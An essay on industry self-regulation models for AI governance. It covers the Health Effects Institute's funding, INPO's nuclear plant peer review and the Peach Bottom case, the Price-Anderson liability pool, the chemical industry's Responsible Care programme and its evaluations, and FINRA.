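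HEI has since published findings that bear more directly on its carmaker sponsors. Its 2010 review of research on traffic pollution found strong evidence that exposure makes asthma worse in children. The Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes a study, led by Perry Hystad of Oregon State University, which found that national limits on tailpipe emissions had probably reduced harm to newborn babies. Neither finding would help a carmaker argue against stricter limits. HEI also funded a longer follow-up of the Cancer Society participants. DieselNet's *New HEI study confirms health risks from particle pollution* (2009) reported that the follow-up again confirmed the risk and suggested that deaths from heart disease might be much higher than researchers had thought.

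For an AI research fund, the useful part of this model is probably that its funders have conflicting interests. Independent committees help, but they still need funding after they publish unwelcome findings. If a company quit HEI over such findings, EPA would still contribute its share and use the research when writing its next rule. The AI Safety Fund lacks this protection because its philanthropic backers aren't regulators.

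### Federal money in 2025 and 2026

HEI's even split has recently tilted. Its accounts run to the end of June each year:

| | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for air-pollution research | $4.30 million | $2.22 million |
| EPA contracts for energy research | $2.38 million | $5.14 million |
| Industry contributions | $5.27 million | $5.25 million |
| Other revenue | $1.01 million | $0.64 million |
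| Total revenue | $12.97 million | $13.25 million |
| Total spending | $15.15 million | $15.74 million |

EPA's grants for the core air-pollution programme fell by almost half, and the accounts include no explanation. Contracts for separate energy work, mainly on oil and gas production, more than replaced the lost cash. But HEI spent more than it received in both years, and its net assets fell from $10.6 million to $5.9 million.

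Fewer companies now sponsor the Health Effects Institute, but industry's total contribution has not fallen. The institute's undated *HEI Sponsors* lists 24 vehicle and engine makers, while its 2025 annual report lists 19, without Caterpillar, John Deere, Kia, Mazda and PACCAR.

A new EPA grant, which began in September 2025, gives HEI $15 million over five years. The average of $3 million a year is more than the institute received in the year to June 2025 but 30 per cent less than it received the year before. The money comes from EPA's air office. This mattered because EPA's research office, which the undated list also names as a sponsor, was about to be broken up. Harvard EELP's *EPA Eliminated Office of Research and Development* (2026) dates the start of the break-up to September 22, three weeks after the grant began.

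A fund that gets half its money from one government agency can be exposed to cuts in that agency's budget. For the 2026 financial year, the president asked Congress to cut EPA's budget by 54 per cent, to $4.16 billion (EPA, 2025). The bill that congressional negotiators produced in January 2026 cut EPA's science and technology account by only 1.6 per cent, to $744 million, according to a budget table from ECOS (2026), the association of state environmental agencies. Neither document establishes how much HEI will receive. If EPA pays the average of $3 million a year and industry keeps giving $5.25 million, companies will supply about 64 per cent of the combined total, and the institute will have lost the balance between government and industry funding that made its findings hard to dismiss.

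## Nuclear power: peer review after Three Mile Island

A research institute can find ways to prevent accidents, but it can't make companies use them. To get such measures adopted, American nuclear operators set up a separate body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), after part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. INPO inspects and grades every commercial nuclear plant in the United States, and its president announces the grades at a meeting of the chief executives whose companies own the plants.

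A presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident recommended strict federal rules and also told the nuclear industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) two months later, in December 1979. The national commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry, and its January 2011 report described how INPO worked.

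Officials remembered each nuclear utility before the accident as an "island unto itself", according to Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a book on INPO that the oil spill commission drew on. After Three Mile Island, operators could see that the worst-run plant might put all of them out of business, which is what Rees's title refers to.

Utilities pay for INPO according to the number of reactors they own, and their chief executives make up most of its board. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, or about $950,000 for each of the 104 reactors then running. The total budget was 33 times the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 revenue. Much of the money goes to salaries that match the industry's, so that inspectors know at least as much as the people they inspect. In January 2026 INPO had 300 staff and about 60 more people on loan from the industry (Gallier 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy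 for industry growth*).

### One evaluation

When the oil spill commission looked at INPO, INPO was evaluating each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, and a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. The rest were peers who joined for that one visit and could not come from the company under inspection.

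The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant and two weeks on site. Its members watched the staff in simulator exercises and, where possible, during a real start-up or shutdown. They also examined maintenance, engineering, training, and how well the plant found and fixed its own mistakes. Writing the report took another week, and reviewing it with INPO's president could take one more. INPO avoided checklists because it didn't want plants to concentrate on ticking boxes.

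Each site then got a grade from 1 (the best) to 5. About 40 per cent received a 1, between 40 and 50 per cent a 2, and 10 to 15 per cent a 3 or 4. INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s.

The companies' chief executives learned the grades at a conference, usually in November. INPO's president took the 26 of them into a private room and went through every site, and anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain it there. At dinner afterwards, in front of all the guests, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1, which a former chief nuclear officer compared to winning an Academy Award. One chief executive described the effect as having "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer."

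Every plant had to reply to its INPO report with a list of planned repairs and changes. INPO checked weak plants more often and arranged for other companies to lend them staff. It put useful lessons on a private website without naming the plant they came from. Only chief executives and site managers saw a plant's results. However, INPO met four times a year with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, and told it about serious problems at particular plants.

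Keeping inspection reports secret probably makes plant staff more candid, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether INPO grades strictly. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has accused INPO of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough and has questioned whether it can be impartial when the industry funds it. Inspectors borrowed from other plants know where problems are likely to be, but they may also go easy on people who could be inspecting them next year.

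### Peach Bottom

INPO faced its hardest test at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant whose operator, Philadelphia Electric, resisted INPO's criticism for three years. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described this history in a letter to a committee of Philadelphia Electric's directors on January 11, 1988. The company's president later forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

INPO's inspectors found declining performance in December 1984 and told the chief executive that supervision and accountability were weak. They came back early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a grade of 5. Managers reacted so defensively that Pate sent the chief executive a special letter, and in April 1986 Pate went to Philadelphia to meet with him privately. In June the Nuclear Regulatory Commission fined the company $200,000 for a series of operator errors, which it linked to complacency. INPO's evaluation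 that October found some improvement and raised the grade to 4.

Late in 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric to make the control-room staff more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers reported the operators' conduct to the company's managers, and when that achieved nothing they went to the NRC. On March 31, 1987, after reports that operators were sleeping on shift, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down.

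The oil spill commission credited INPO's concerns with prompting the order to shut down Peach Bottom. Pate's chronology suggests that INPO played a smaller role. INPO had diagnosed the bad management more than two years earlier, but it was the engineers who reported the operators. The commission also wrote that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, yet the 5 that Peach Bottom received after its December 1985 evaluation did not close the plant.

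INPO had more influence once the plant was shut. At the chief executive's request, it formed a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the recovery. In August 1987 the company sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly consulting the panel. Pate warned the directors' committee that any improvements were "not likely to be sustained" because headquarters hadn't changed its approach. INPO inspected the plant again in September and gave it another rating of 5. In October the chief executive asked INPO's team, in effect, why it was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

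That December the company refused to let INPO see its internal investigation, a stack of documents about seven inches high, and relented only after Pate insisted. Witnesses alleged that everyone in the control room had once been asleep at the same time, and that operators had played video games and had rubber-band fights there. In his January letter Pate called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation." He pointed out that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs, while nobody at headquarters appeared to have been held accountable.

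Pate also asked the company to give the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC's chairman. Austin sent it to the NRC on January 29, with a note that the letter raised "no new substantive issues." He resigned five days later, after the letter became public, according to a chronology by TMIA, a campaign group. The NRC (1988) recorded that in April the company's new chief executive confirmed that the shutdown order had been necessary.

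The NRC allowed a restart in 1989. By then the shutdown had cost the company about $250 million, including its share of a record $1.25 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1987) noted that objectors were contesting the company's right to charge customers for the replacement power.

Three years of repeated private criticism had produced promises and reorganisations. Senior executives began to lose their jobs only after the NRC had closed the plant and Pate had shown the evidence to people who could hurt the company. INPO's main contribution was a detailed and damning account by fellow nuclear operators, whom management couldn't dismiss as outsiders who didn't understand the business.

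### The licence, the insurer and the shared bill

The NRC can stop a plant from running, and plant owners know that INPO will report serious trouble to the NRC. The NRC also depends on INPO. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes NRC chair Ho Nieh as saying that INPO's reviews were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does." A former NRC official told Camacho that the agency had in effect delegated some of its authority over operations and maintenance training to INPO.

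Insurance adds a financial penalty, although it can also make a firm less careful because somebody else pays for the damage (moral hazard). Nuclear plant operators insure against damage on their own sites through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by the companies it insures. If one of them is careless, the others bear part of the loss.

NEIL's staff may read the ratings at INPO's office but don't get copies. Sites with top ratings pay lower premiums. A company that leaves INPO must tell NEIL and explain how it will arrange equally good oversight. No company had ever left when the oil spill commission reported, and the commission expected NEIL's board to quickly discuss cancelling the insurance coverage of any that did.

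NRC rules require at least $1.06 billion of on-site property insurance at each reactor site, and NEIL is the only company that provides it, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. A utility that resigned from INPO could lose this insurance, and with it the ability to run its plant legally. INPO membership is therefore close to compulsory for an established operator, although it is formally voluntary. INPO has 22 members, and every organisation licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged continuously. None has stayed out, unlike the fifth developer in the earlier example, which did best by doing so.

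Harm to the public comes under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. If an accident happens, the site's own liability insurance pays the first $500 million. After that, the owners of all reactors with a capacity of at least 100 megawatts must contribute equally, wherever the accident took place. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current figures:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
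| Maximum payment per reactor | $158.0 million |
| With a possible 5 per cent surcharge | $165.9 million |
| Reactors in the pool | 95 |
| Shared pool, without surcharge | $15.0 billion |
| Total per accident, with surcharge and the site's own insurance | $16.3 billion |
| Most that a reactor pays in one year | $24.7 million |

Suppose an accident causes $5 billion of damage to the public. The site's insurance pays $0.5 billion, and nuclear companies split the remaining $4.5 billion equally across 95 reactors, or about $47 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors, none of them involved in the accident, would owe about $474 million over two years, so it has a good reason to care how other companies run their plants.

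On his blog, the writer Jack Devanney calls this arrangement a "suicide pact" and argues that it gave rise to INPO. The historical evidence for that is limited. Insurers paid about $71 million over Three Mile Island and had $140 million available for the site, so other operators owed nothing. No accident has used the shared layer. In 1979 utilities probably worried less about shared liability than about the public and the government turning against nuclear power altogether.

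The Price-Anderson payment is the same for every reactor, so a company can't reduce its share by being careful. The act gives operators a reason to watch each other, and NEIL's premiums reward them for looking after their own plants.

Critics of the act call its cap a subsidy because operators don't pay for damage above it. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The act would limit liability for a similar accident at one American site to $47.8 billion, and Congress would decide who paid the rest.

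### Better results, and a hole in a reactor lid

In the decades after INPO's founding, American reactors had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, and the oil spill commission reported that collective radiation accident rates had fallen to a sixth of their level in the 1980s. The average reactor's capacity factor, its output as a share of what it could produce by running at full power all year, rose from less than 60 per cent in 1980 to about 90 per cent by the early 2000s. Camacho describes 1998 research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effect and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

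It is still hard to know how much of this to credit to INPO. Every operator joined, so there are no non-member plants for comparison. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Owners had a financial reason to avoid emergency shutdowns, since recovering from even a simple one costs roughly $10 million, according to an INPO executive. Competition in some states in the 1990s gave owners another reason to run their plants for more hours, and the closure of some weak plants raised the average performance of those still operating.

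A better test would be whether plants improved faster after INPO gave them a bad grade, though some would anyway, because an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a better one. Outsiders can't run this test while the grades are confidential.

Fewer shutdowns don't necessarily mean a lower risk of disaster. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining held back the high-pressure water inside. The corrosion had gone on for years, and neither INPO's evaluations nor the NRC's inspections had stopped it. The NRC had let the owner postpone the shutdown needed for an inspection from the end of 2001 until February 2002. After the discovery, the plant stayed closed for two years.

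Davis-Besse could lose its licence, had a mutual insurer and a share in the Price-Anderson pool, and received regular visits from INPO. The threat of penalties did little good there because nobody recognised the damage in time. At Peach Bottom, by contrast, inspectors had identified bad management but couldn't get the company to fix it.

### Start-ups that have not joined

INPO's near-complete coverage may not last. Nine companies are taking part in a US Department of Energy pilot programme for new reactor designs. In April 2026, Camacho found that only one of them, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join, while an adviser to another company, Aalo Atomics, said it was "too early" to commit fully before the company knew how the NRC would oversee very small commercial reactors. INPO replied that it was in contact with most of the leading firms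 in the new market. It has invited newcomers to join a committee that will help shape its support for them.

Start-ups have less reason than utilities to accept INPO's oversight. Most have never built a reactor, so they haven't seen that oversight make their own plants more reliable. Those with reactors below 100 megawatts also fall outside the Price-Anderson pool, so they would owe nothing for an accident at someone else's plant. Under current rules, such a reactor needs at most $74 million of liability insurance, and the government covers public damage above the required amount up to a total of $560 million. The older utilities wouldn't have to contribute to the cost of an accident at a start-up's small reactor, but they would suffer from the public reaction.

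The NRC plans to cut back its inspections of power plants, and Nieh has justified the cuts by citing the industry's strong safety culture. That seems risky if companies with a different safety culture stay outside INPO. Insurers may lead some of them to join, because insurers use INPO's standards to decide whom to cover and at what price.

### An INPO for oil and an INPO for AI

The oil spill commission wanted the oil industry to create its own safety institute, but only to supplement government regulation. It saw that oil companies had the same incentive as nuclear operators, since a disaster at one company had harmed the whole industry. The government also controlled access to the seabed and could make membership in the institute a condition of a drilling lease.

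It was less sure that the details would transfer. Oil companies worked in many more places, with more varied technology. Their executives wanted assurance that joint safety work wouldn't lead to antitrust claims. Michael Bromwich, the official in charge of offshore drilling, warned that companies might not want inspectors to see their technical secrets.

The commission also insisted that the institute be separate from the industry's lobby, the American Petroleum Institute. An industry representative had told the commission that the lobby's safety standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator". The Frontier Model Forum, whose board includes policy executives from its member companies, would face similar suspicion if it started grading those companies.

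Much of the writing on AI is more hopeful. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw four lessons from nuclear power and four from aviation, and conclude that voluntary safety bodies can be useful in AI. They make recommendations to national regulators as well as to groups such as the Forum. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such comparisons, calls the work on domestic safety regulation "quite optimistic" about building on methods proven in other industries.

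*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) makes the most detailed proposal for using insurance. Trout wants the law to require major AI developers to insure against catastrophes, in a way that encourages them to form a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual. A single insurer can be strict because it has no competitors that might win customers by asking fewer questions. Trout would also bar developers from using pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one company they cover, because nobody outside that company would then have money at stake. He works for an AI insurance company, though he states that it did not fund the research.

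Trout cites sceptics including Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz. The sceptics give examples of insurers that set prices too low to gain market share, failed to coordinate, and encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information. In 2025 Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff applied lessons from cybersecurity insurance to AI in a paper on the limits of regulating AI safety through liability and insurance.

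The small number of frontier developers is another difficulty. If the Forum's six members each contributed the $165.9 million that a reactor owner can owe, they would raise just under $1 billion. To match the $15.8 billion available from 95 reactors, each would have to promise about $2.6 billion. Very large companies might manage that, but smaller developers would struggle, and the total might still not cover the catastrophes that Anthropic described to its investors.

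Peer review would also work differently among competitors. Most utilities were still local monopolies, so Philadelphia Electric's troubles brought its neighbours few new customers, and they could lend it engineers without losing much. An AI developer whose rival got a 5 might hope to take over the rival's business, and would be reluctant to let the rival's engineers spend two weeks examining its own systems. An AI institute could rely on permanent staff and outside researchers instead, but would lose some of the practical knowledge that made INPO's criticism hard to dismiss.

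A visit every two years would be much too slow for companies that release new models every few months. Nuclear inspectors also had fixed sites, a few familiar designs, and simple metrics such as emergency shutdowns and radiation exposure. AI developers have a less settled idea of what a well-run laboratory looks like, although INPO too needed a few years to develop its inspections.

Fear of a shared disaster is a closer parallel between the nuclear and AI industries. Anthropic has warned that one company's accident could damage the whole industry's reputation, which is close to Rees's account of the utilities. But a utility stood to lose decades of income from a plant, while an AI developer that expects the race to be decided soon may accept the risk of an accident.

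The lack of a licensing agency is probably the biggest obstacle. Electric utilities behaved differently where regulators held back. When political opposition blocked rules on storing toxic coal ash, utilities that had opposed the rules relied on their industry's voluntary plan, and the EPA stepped back. In 2008, an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the waste.

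American AI developers need no federal licence to release a model, so an AI version of INPO that wrote a letter as harsh as Pate's would have no licensing agency to send it to. A compulsory insurer of the kind Trout proposes could do part of a licensing agency's job by refusing cover. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, instead proposes a standards body under federal oversight, modelled on the securities industry's self-regulator rather than on INPO.

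## Chemicals: what Responsible Care achieved with and without sanctions

INPO's nuclear inspectors could take their findings to an agency with the power to close a plant. The American chemical industry's self-regulation programme, Responsible Care, had no such backing. Companies graded their own compliance from the late 1980s until 2005, when certification by outside auditors became compulsory. Federal law requires chemical plants to report their toxic emissions whether or not their owners take part in the programme, so economists have been able to test whether either version worked.

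### A code as the price of membership

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990. Industry polls found that people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. A careful company could therefore do little to improve its own reputation while others kept having accidents.

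The industry's trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association and now the American Chemistry Council, responded by changing its membership rules. Its board approved Responsible Care in September 1988, and on October 30 the members made participation an obligation of membership, according to its handbook, *Responsible Care*. A decade later, the association had about 180 members, which produced most of the industry's output.

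Members had to adopt ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes covered pollution, process safety, employees' health, distribution, the use of products by customers, and relations with neighbours. They required certain practices but set no performance targets. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy it by redesigning its production or by using less paper in its offices. The Frontier Model Forum's entry conditions don't set a required level of safety either.

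Each year, every company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the assessment and sent it to the association. One of the association's publications said companies could "move at the pace that's right for them". A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Chief executives of leading firms pressed the laggards at regional meetings, and the association offered help to companies that seemed slow.

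In 1996 the association added a voluntary peer review. The reviewers checked whether a company had suitable management systems but did not measure its emissions or look for breaches of the law, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013).

### Dirtier members, slower progress

King and Lenox studied the self-graded version of the programme using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Members owned about a third of the plants. The emissions figures came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register that manufacturers above a certain size must report to.

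The study gave more weight to chemicals that trigger an emergency report at smaller spill sizes, because a simple total of pounds would have counted mild and highly toxic chemicals equally. The reporting threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. The study then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

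Responsible Care members were bigger than non-members, more focused on chemicals and better known, judging by which company and brand names business students recognised. Members also worked in dirtier branches of the industry and polluted more than non-members in the same branch.

Adverse selection occurs when a scheme attracts the participants its organizers least want, as when people who know they are ill are the most eager to buy health insurance. A badly run chemical company had a lot to gain from the Responsible Care badge, which made it look like every other company and let it claim after an accident that it had followed accepted practice. A safety body for AI would run the same risk, because the developer with the weakest safeguards may value the label most.

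But adverse selection may not explain why dirty firms were members. Most companies had presumably joined the association years before it imposed the code, so they can't have joined for the reputation the code offered. King and Lenox also found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join after 1990 or that clean ones left.

Members and non-members differed, so a simple comparison of the two is misleading. If companies joined because they were struggling to cut pollution, they would improve slowly even if the programme helped them. The programme would seem to have caused cuts it didn't cause if companies joined because they were about to clean up anyway.

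King and Lenox dealt with this in two ways. They first compared members' yearly improvement with that of non-members, allowing for size, starting emissions and the other traits they had measured. Members improved more slowly relative to their branch of the industry, and the difference was statistically significant. They then controlled for every fixed trait of a company, measured or not, by looking only at whether its own progress changed when it joined or left. They found no significant effect, but few companies had joined or left, so this test relied on little data. They were cautious about concluding that the programme did harm, but more confident that it hadn't helped.

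They also compared the years before and after 1990. Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, and the industry improved faster after the programme began. But the faster improvement came from non-members, while members kept improving at about their old rate. The programme may have drawn public attention to companies outside it, or members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked worse than they were.

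### Correcting for who joined

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) addressed the selection problem more directly in a later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, which followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. They looked for instrumental variables, which are influences on a company's decision to join that had no direct bearing on pollution at the plant under study.

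*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's work, gives an example. If regulators in New Jersey forced Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, joining Responsible Care would cost Dow less, because it would have to make some of the cuts anyway, so Dow would be more likely to join. Its Louisiana plant would then also belong to a member, although nothing in Louisiana had changed. If plants like the one in Louisiana then polluted less than similar plants whose owners had no such push to join, the programme would probably be the reason. To predict which companies would join, the researchers also used whether a company had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed and how common participation was in its branch of the industry.

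"Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution? Responsible Care in the Chemical Industry" found that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. Pollution at all the plants in the sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of that decline.

The method assumes that pressure on one plant doesn't change pollution at another. If Dow brought cleaner technology from New Jersey to Louisiana, Responsible Care's true effect would be even worse than the study estimates. If Dow instead moved its dirtiest production to Louisiana, the true effect would be better than the estimate.

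The exact figure is somewhat doubtful. The earlier version, with 2,735 plants, found no reduction in pollution relative to plant size, and only some of its calculations showed air pollution increasing, by 7 to 9 per cent. It did find evidence of adverse selection, because members looked worse before the correction than after it, as they would if companies that found cuts difficult were more likely to join. Neither version found that the programme made the average member's plant cleaner.

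### Accidents may be different

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a better result for safety. They studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Members had 1.59 such accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 for non-members. But after correcting for which companies joined, they estimated that the programme prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 member plants, a cut of 69 per cent.

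That is a large effect to estimate from 304 accidents, and it was significant only at the 10 per cent level rather than the usual 5. It also implies that without Responsible Care the members would have had 4.31 accidents a year for every 100 plants, nearly four times the non-members' rate, which is hard to believe. When the researchers matched plants with similar ones instead, the reduction shrank to 0.66 accidents. They found no significant effect on fatal accidents alone.

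Their explanation for the contrast with pollution is still a good one. Preventing accidents saves a company money on insurance and lawsuits, and a chief executive who must sign a safety report may pay more attention to safety. Workers also want a safe plant. But cutting emissions often requires expensive equipment, and a company may earn nothing from reducing a pollutant that the law allows. On this account, a code without sanctions works best where companies already have a reason to follow it.

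### After outside certification

In 2002 the association responded to King and Lenox's findings in The Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). It said it had replaced the old codes with "a modernized management system" and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. It also noted that the United Nations summit in Johannesburg had just recognised Responsible Care as a leading initiative. Certification of the whole management system became compulsory in 2005, and companies had until the end of 2007 to complete their audits.

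By 2002, legal requirements covered 75 per cent of the original Responsible Care activities, up from 13 per cent in 1988, according to figures cited by Vidovic and colleagues. Non-members had to meet those requirements too.

Two studies tested whether certification had an effect. Both compared the change at members' plants after 2005 with the change at non-members' plants over the same years. If emissions fell by 20 per cent in both groups, the estimated effect of certification would be zero. This method cancels out any lasting difference between the groups, including the members' dirtier starting point. Both studies also corrected for the fact that companies chose whether to join.

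*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) covered 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 plants over the same period and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could easily have missed a modest improvement. Some members may also have improved their practices before 2005, once they knew auditors were coming, which would make certification look less useful than it was.

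A likelier reason for the disappointing results is that the auditors checked only whether a company had a system for setting environmental goals and tracking progress towards them, so a company with modest goals could still be certified. The studies of certification don't support King's later claim, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that his research with Lenox helped Responsible Care "achieve its promise". King cites a federal report for this claim. The model is still spreading, though. In February 2026 Canada's chemical association agreed to make the American certification its members' only route to compliance, according to the American Chemistry Council (2026).

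### The association's figures

The American Chemistry Council publishes its members' results, mostly as changes since 2017. The latest safety figures are in *Responsible Care® Safety By The Numbers* (2026), and the emissions figures are in *Responsible Care® Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025).

| Measure | Change since 2017 |
|---|---|
| Employee injuries and illnesses (rate) | −26% |
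| Contractor injuries and illnesses (rate) | −11% |
| Leaks, fires and similar events in the most serious class | −24% |
| Distribution incidents | −26% |
| Hazardous air pollutants | −6% |
| Sulphur oxides (intensity) | −39% |
| Nitrogen oxides (intensity) | −15% |

The industry has claimed larger cuts over longer periods. PCI Magazine's *ACC Recognizes Companies for Responsible Care Efforts* quotes a 70 per cent cut in emissions over the programme's first 16 years, and a later American Chemistry Council flyer gives an 84 per cent cut in members' hazardous releases from 1989 to 2016.

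If the reporting is accurate, these figures show that members have become safer and cleaner, but not that Responsible Care was the cause, because non-members were improving too. Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. The figures for sulphur and nitrogen oxides are also limited because they measure intensity, or emissions relative to production. If a company cuts its intensity by 15 per cent and makes 20 per cent more chemicals, its total emissions rise by 2 per cent (0.85 × 1.20 = 1.02).

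The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate* (2026) claims that the council's members are five times safer than manufacturing as a whole and three times safer than the chemical industry overall. A similar claim in the council's *ACC Members Are Safer and Cleaner Than Ever Before* (2024) compared members' own reports with government statistics for whole industries. That comparison doesn't adjust for differences in size and products between members and other companies, or show whether members were already safer when they joined. A low injury rate may also be a poor guide to the risk of a major accident. Between 1988 and 2001, members had a higher number of serious accidents per plant than non-members.

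Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that members' plants did not cut air pollution faster than non-members' plants once they compared plants with similar past pollution, size and line of business, and corrected for self-selection. Without those adjustments, members appeared to do much better. From 1990 to 2000, air pollution relative to plant size fell by 11.8 per cent a year at their plants and by 2.6 per cent at non-members'. But members started out dirtier, and King and Lenox found that dirty companies tend to improve faster anyway.

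### Why expulsion is a weak threat

The association's stated policy was to revoke the membership of any company that persistently ignored Responsible Care. King and Lenox reported that it had not done so as of 2000. Vidovic and colleagues repeated in 2013 that it had never expelled a member for non-compliance, but relied on research from 2000.

In 2012, 21 state legislators demanded that the association expel Albemarle, Chemtura and ICL Industrial Products, the main makers of brominated flame retardants, for what they called "dirty and deceptive" tactics against state laws, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists. The association answered with an open letter, as PCI Magazine's *State Legislators Speak Out on Chemical Industry Tactics* reported. The demand was awkward for the association, which companies had founded to protect themselves from harmful regulation.

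A company would also have lost little by being expelled. Jennifer Nash, in a chapter published by the US National Academies, points out that companies can enjoy many of a trade association's benefits, such as the results of its lobbying, without joining. In an invented example, a company gets benefits worth 10 as a member and would keep 8 as a non-member, while dues cost 1 and obeying the code costs 1.5. It would net 7.5 as a member and 8 as a non-member.

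| The company's choice | What it ends up with |
|---|---|
| Belongs and obeys the code | 7.5 |
| Belongs and ignores the code | 9 |
| Leaves, or is thrown out | 8 |

This company does best by ignoring the code. Better inspections won't change that, because even certain expulsion would leave it 0.5 better off than compliance. The association would have to offer members a benefit worth more than 0.5 that outsiders couldn't get. If it expelled the company, the association would also lose the company's dues and any influence over it, while the public would go on blaming the whole industry for the company's accidents.

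Companies could also turn to a second trade association, the Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association, which dropped Responsible Care in October 2005, the year certification became compulsory. Its replacement programme let each member choose the tier of requirements it thought most appropriate, according to Chemical Processing's *SOCMA makes a momentous move*. The Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution*, an Australian study of Responsible Care, suggests that most companies may comply voluntarily only if somebody forces the code on the minority of free riders. A trade association can't force a chemical company to comply, because the company can resign and keep making chemicals. An American stockbroker, by contrast, must belong to a self-regulatory organisation to do business with the public.

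## Securities: a self-regulator that brokers must join

A broker-dealer is a firm that trades shares, bonds and other securities for customers or on its own account. Nearly every American broker-dealer that serves the public must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that writes rules for its members, inspects them and can expel them. Members pay for most of its work, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. FINRA oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 people, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). Hassabis would model an AI standards body on FINRA.

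### From an option to a duty

Brokers could at first choose whether to join a self-regulator. The Maloney Act of 1938 let associations of brokers and dealers register with the SEC and police their own members. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered in 1939, and in 2007 it combined with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA.

Brokers could stay out of the NASD, but they lost the discounts that professionals offered each other, because the act allowed an association to forbid its members to give outside brokers better terms than they gave the public. Shad (1983) told the Senate, as chairman of the SEC, that a significant number of firms had nevertheless stayed out by 1964.

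Congress considered requiring brokers to join the NASD but instead let them choose between membership and direct supervision by the SEC, an option known as SECO, for "SEC only". Some brokers affiliated with insurance companies had wanted an alternative because they thought Wall Street firms dominated the NASD and wouldn't understand their business.

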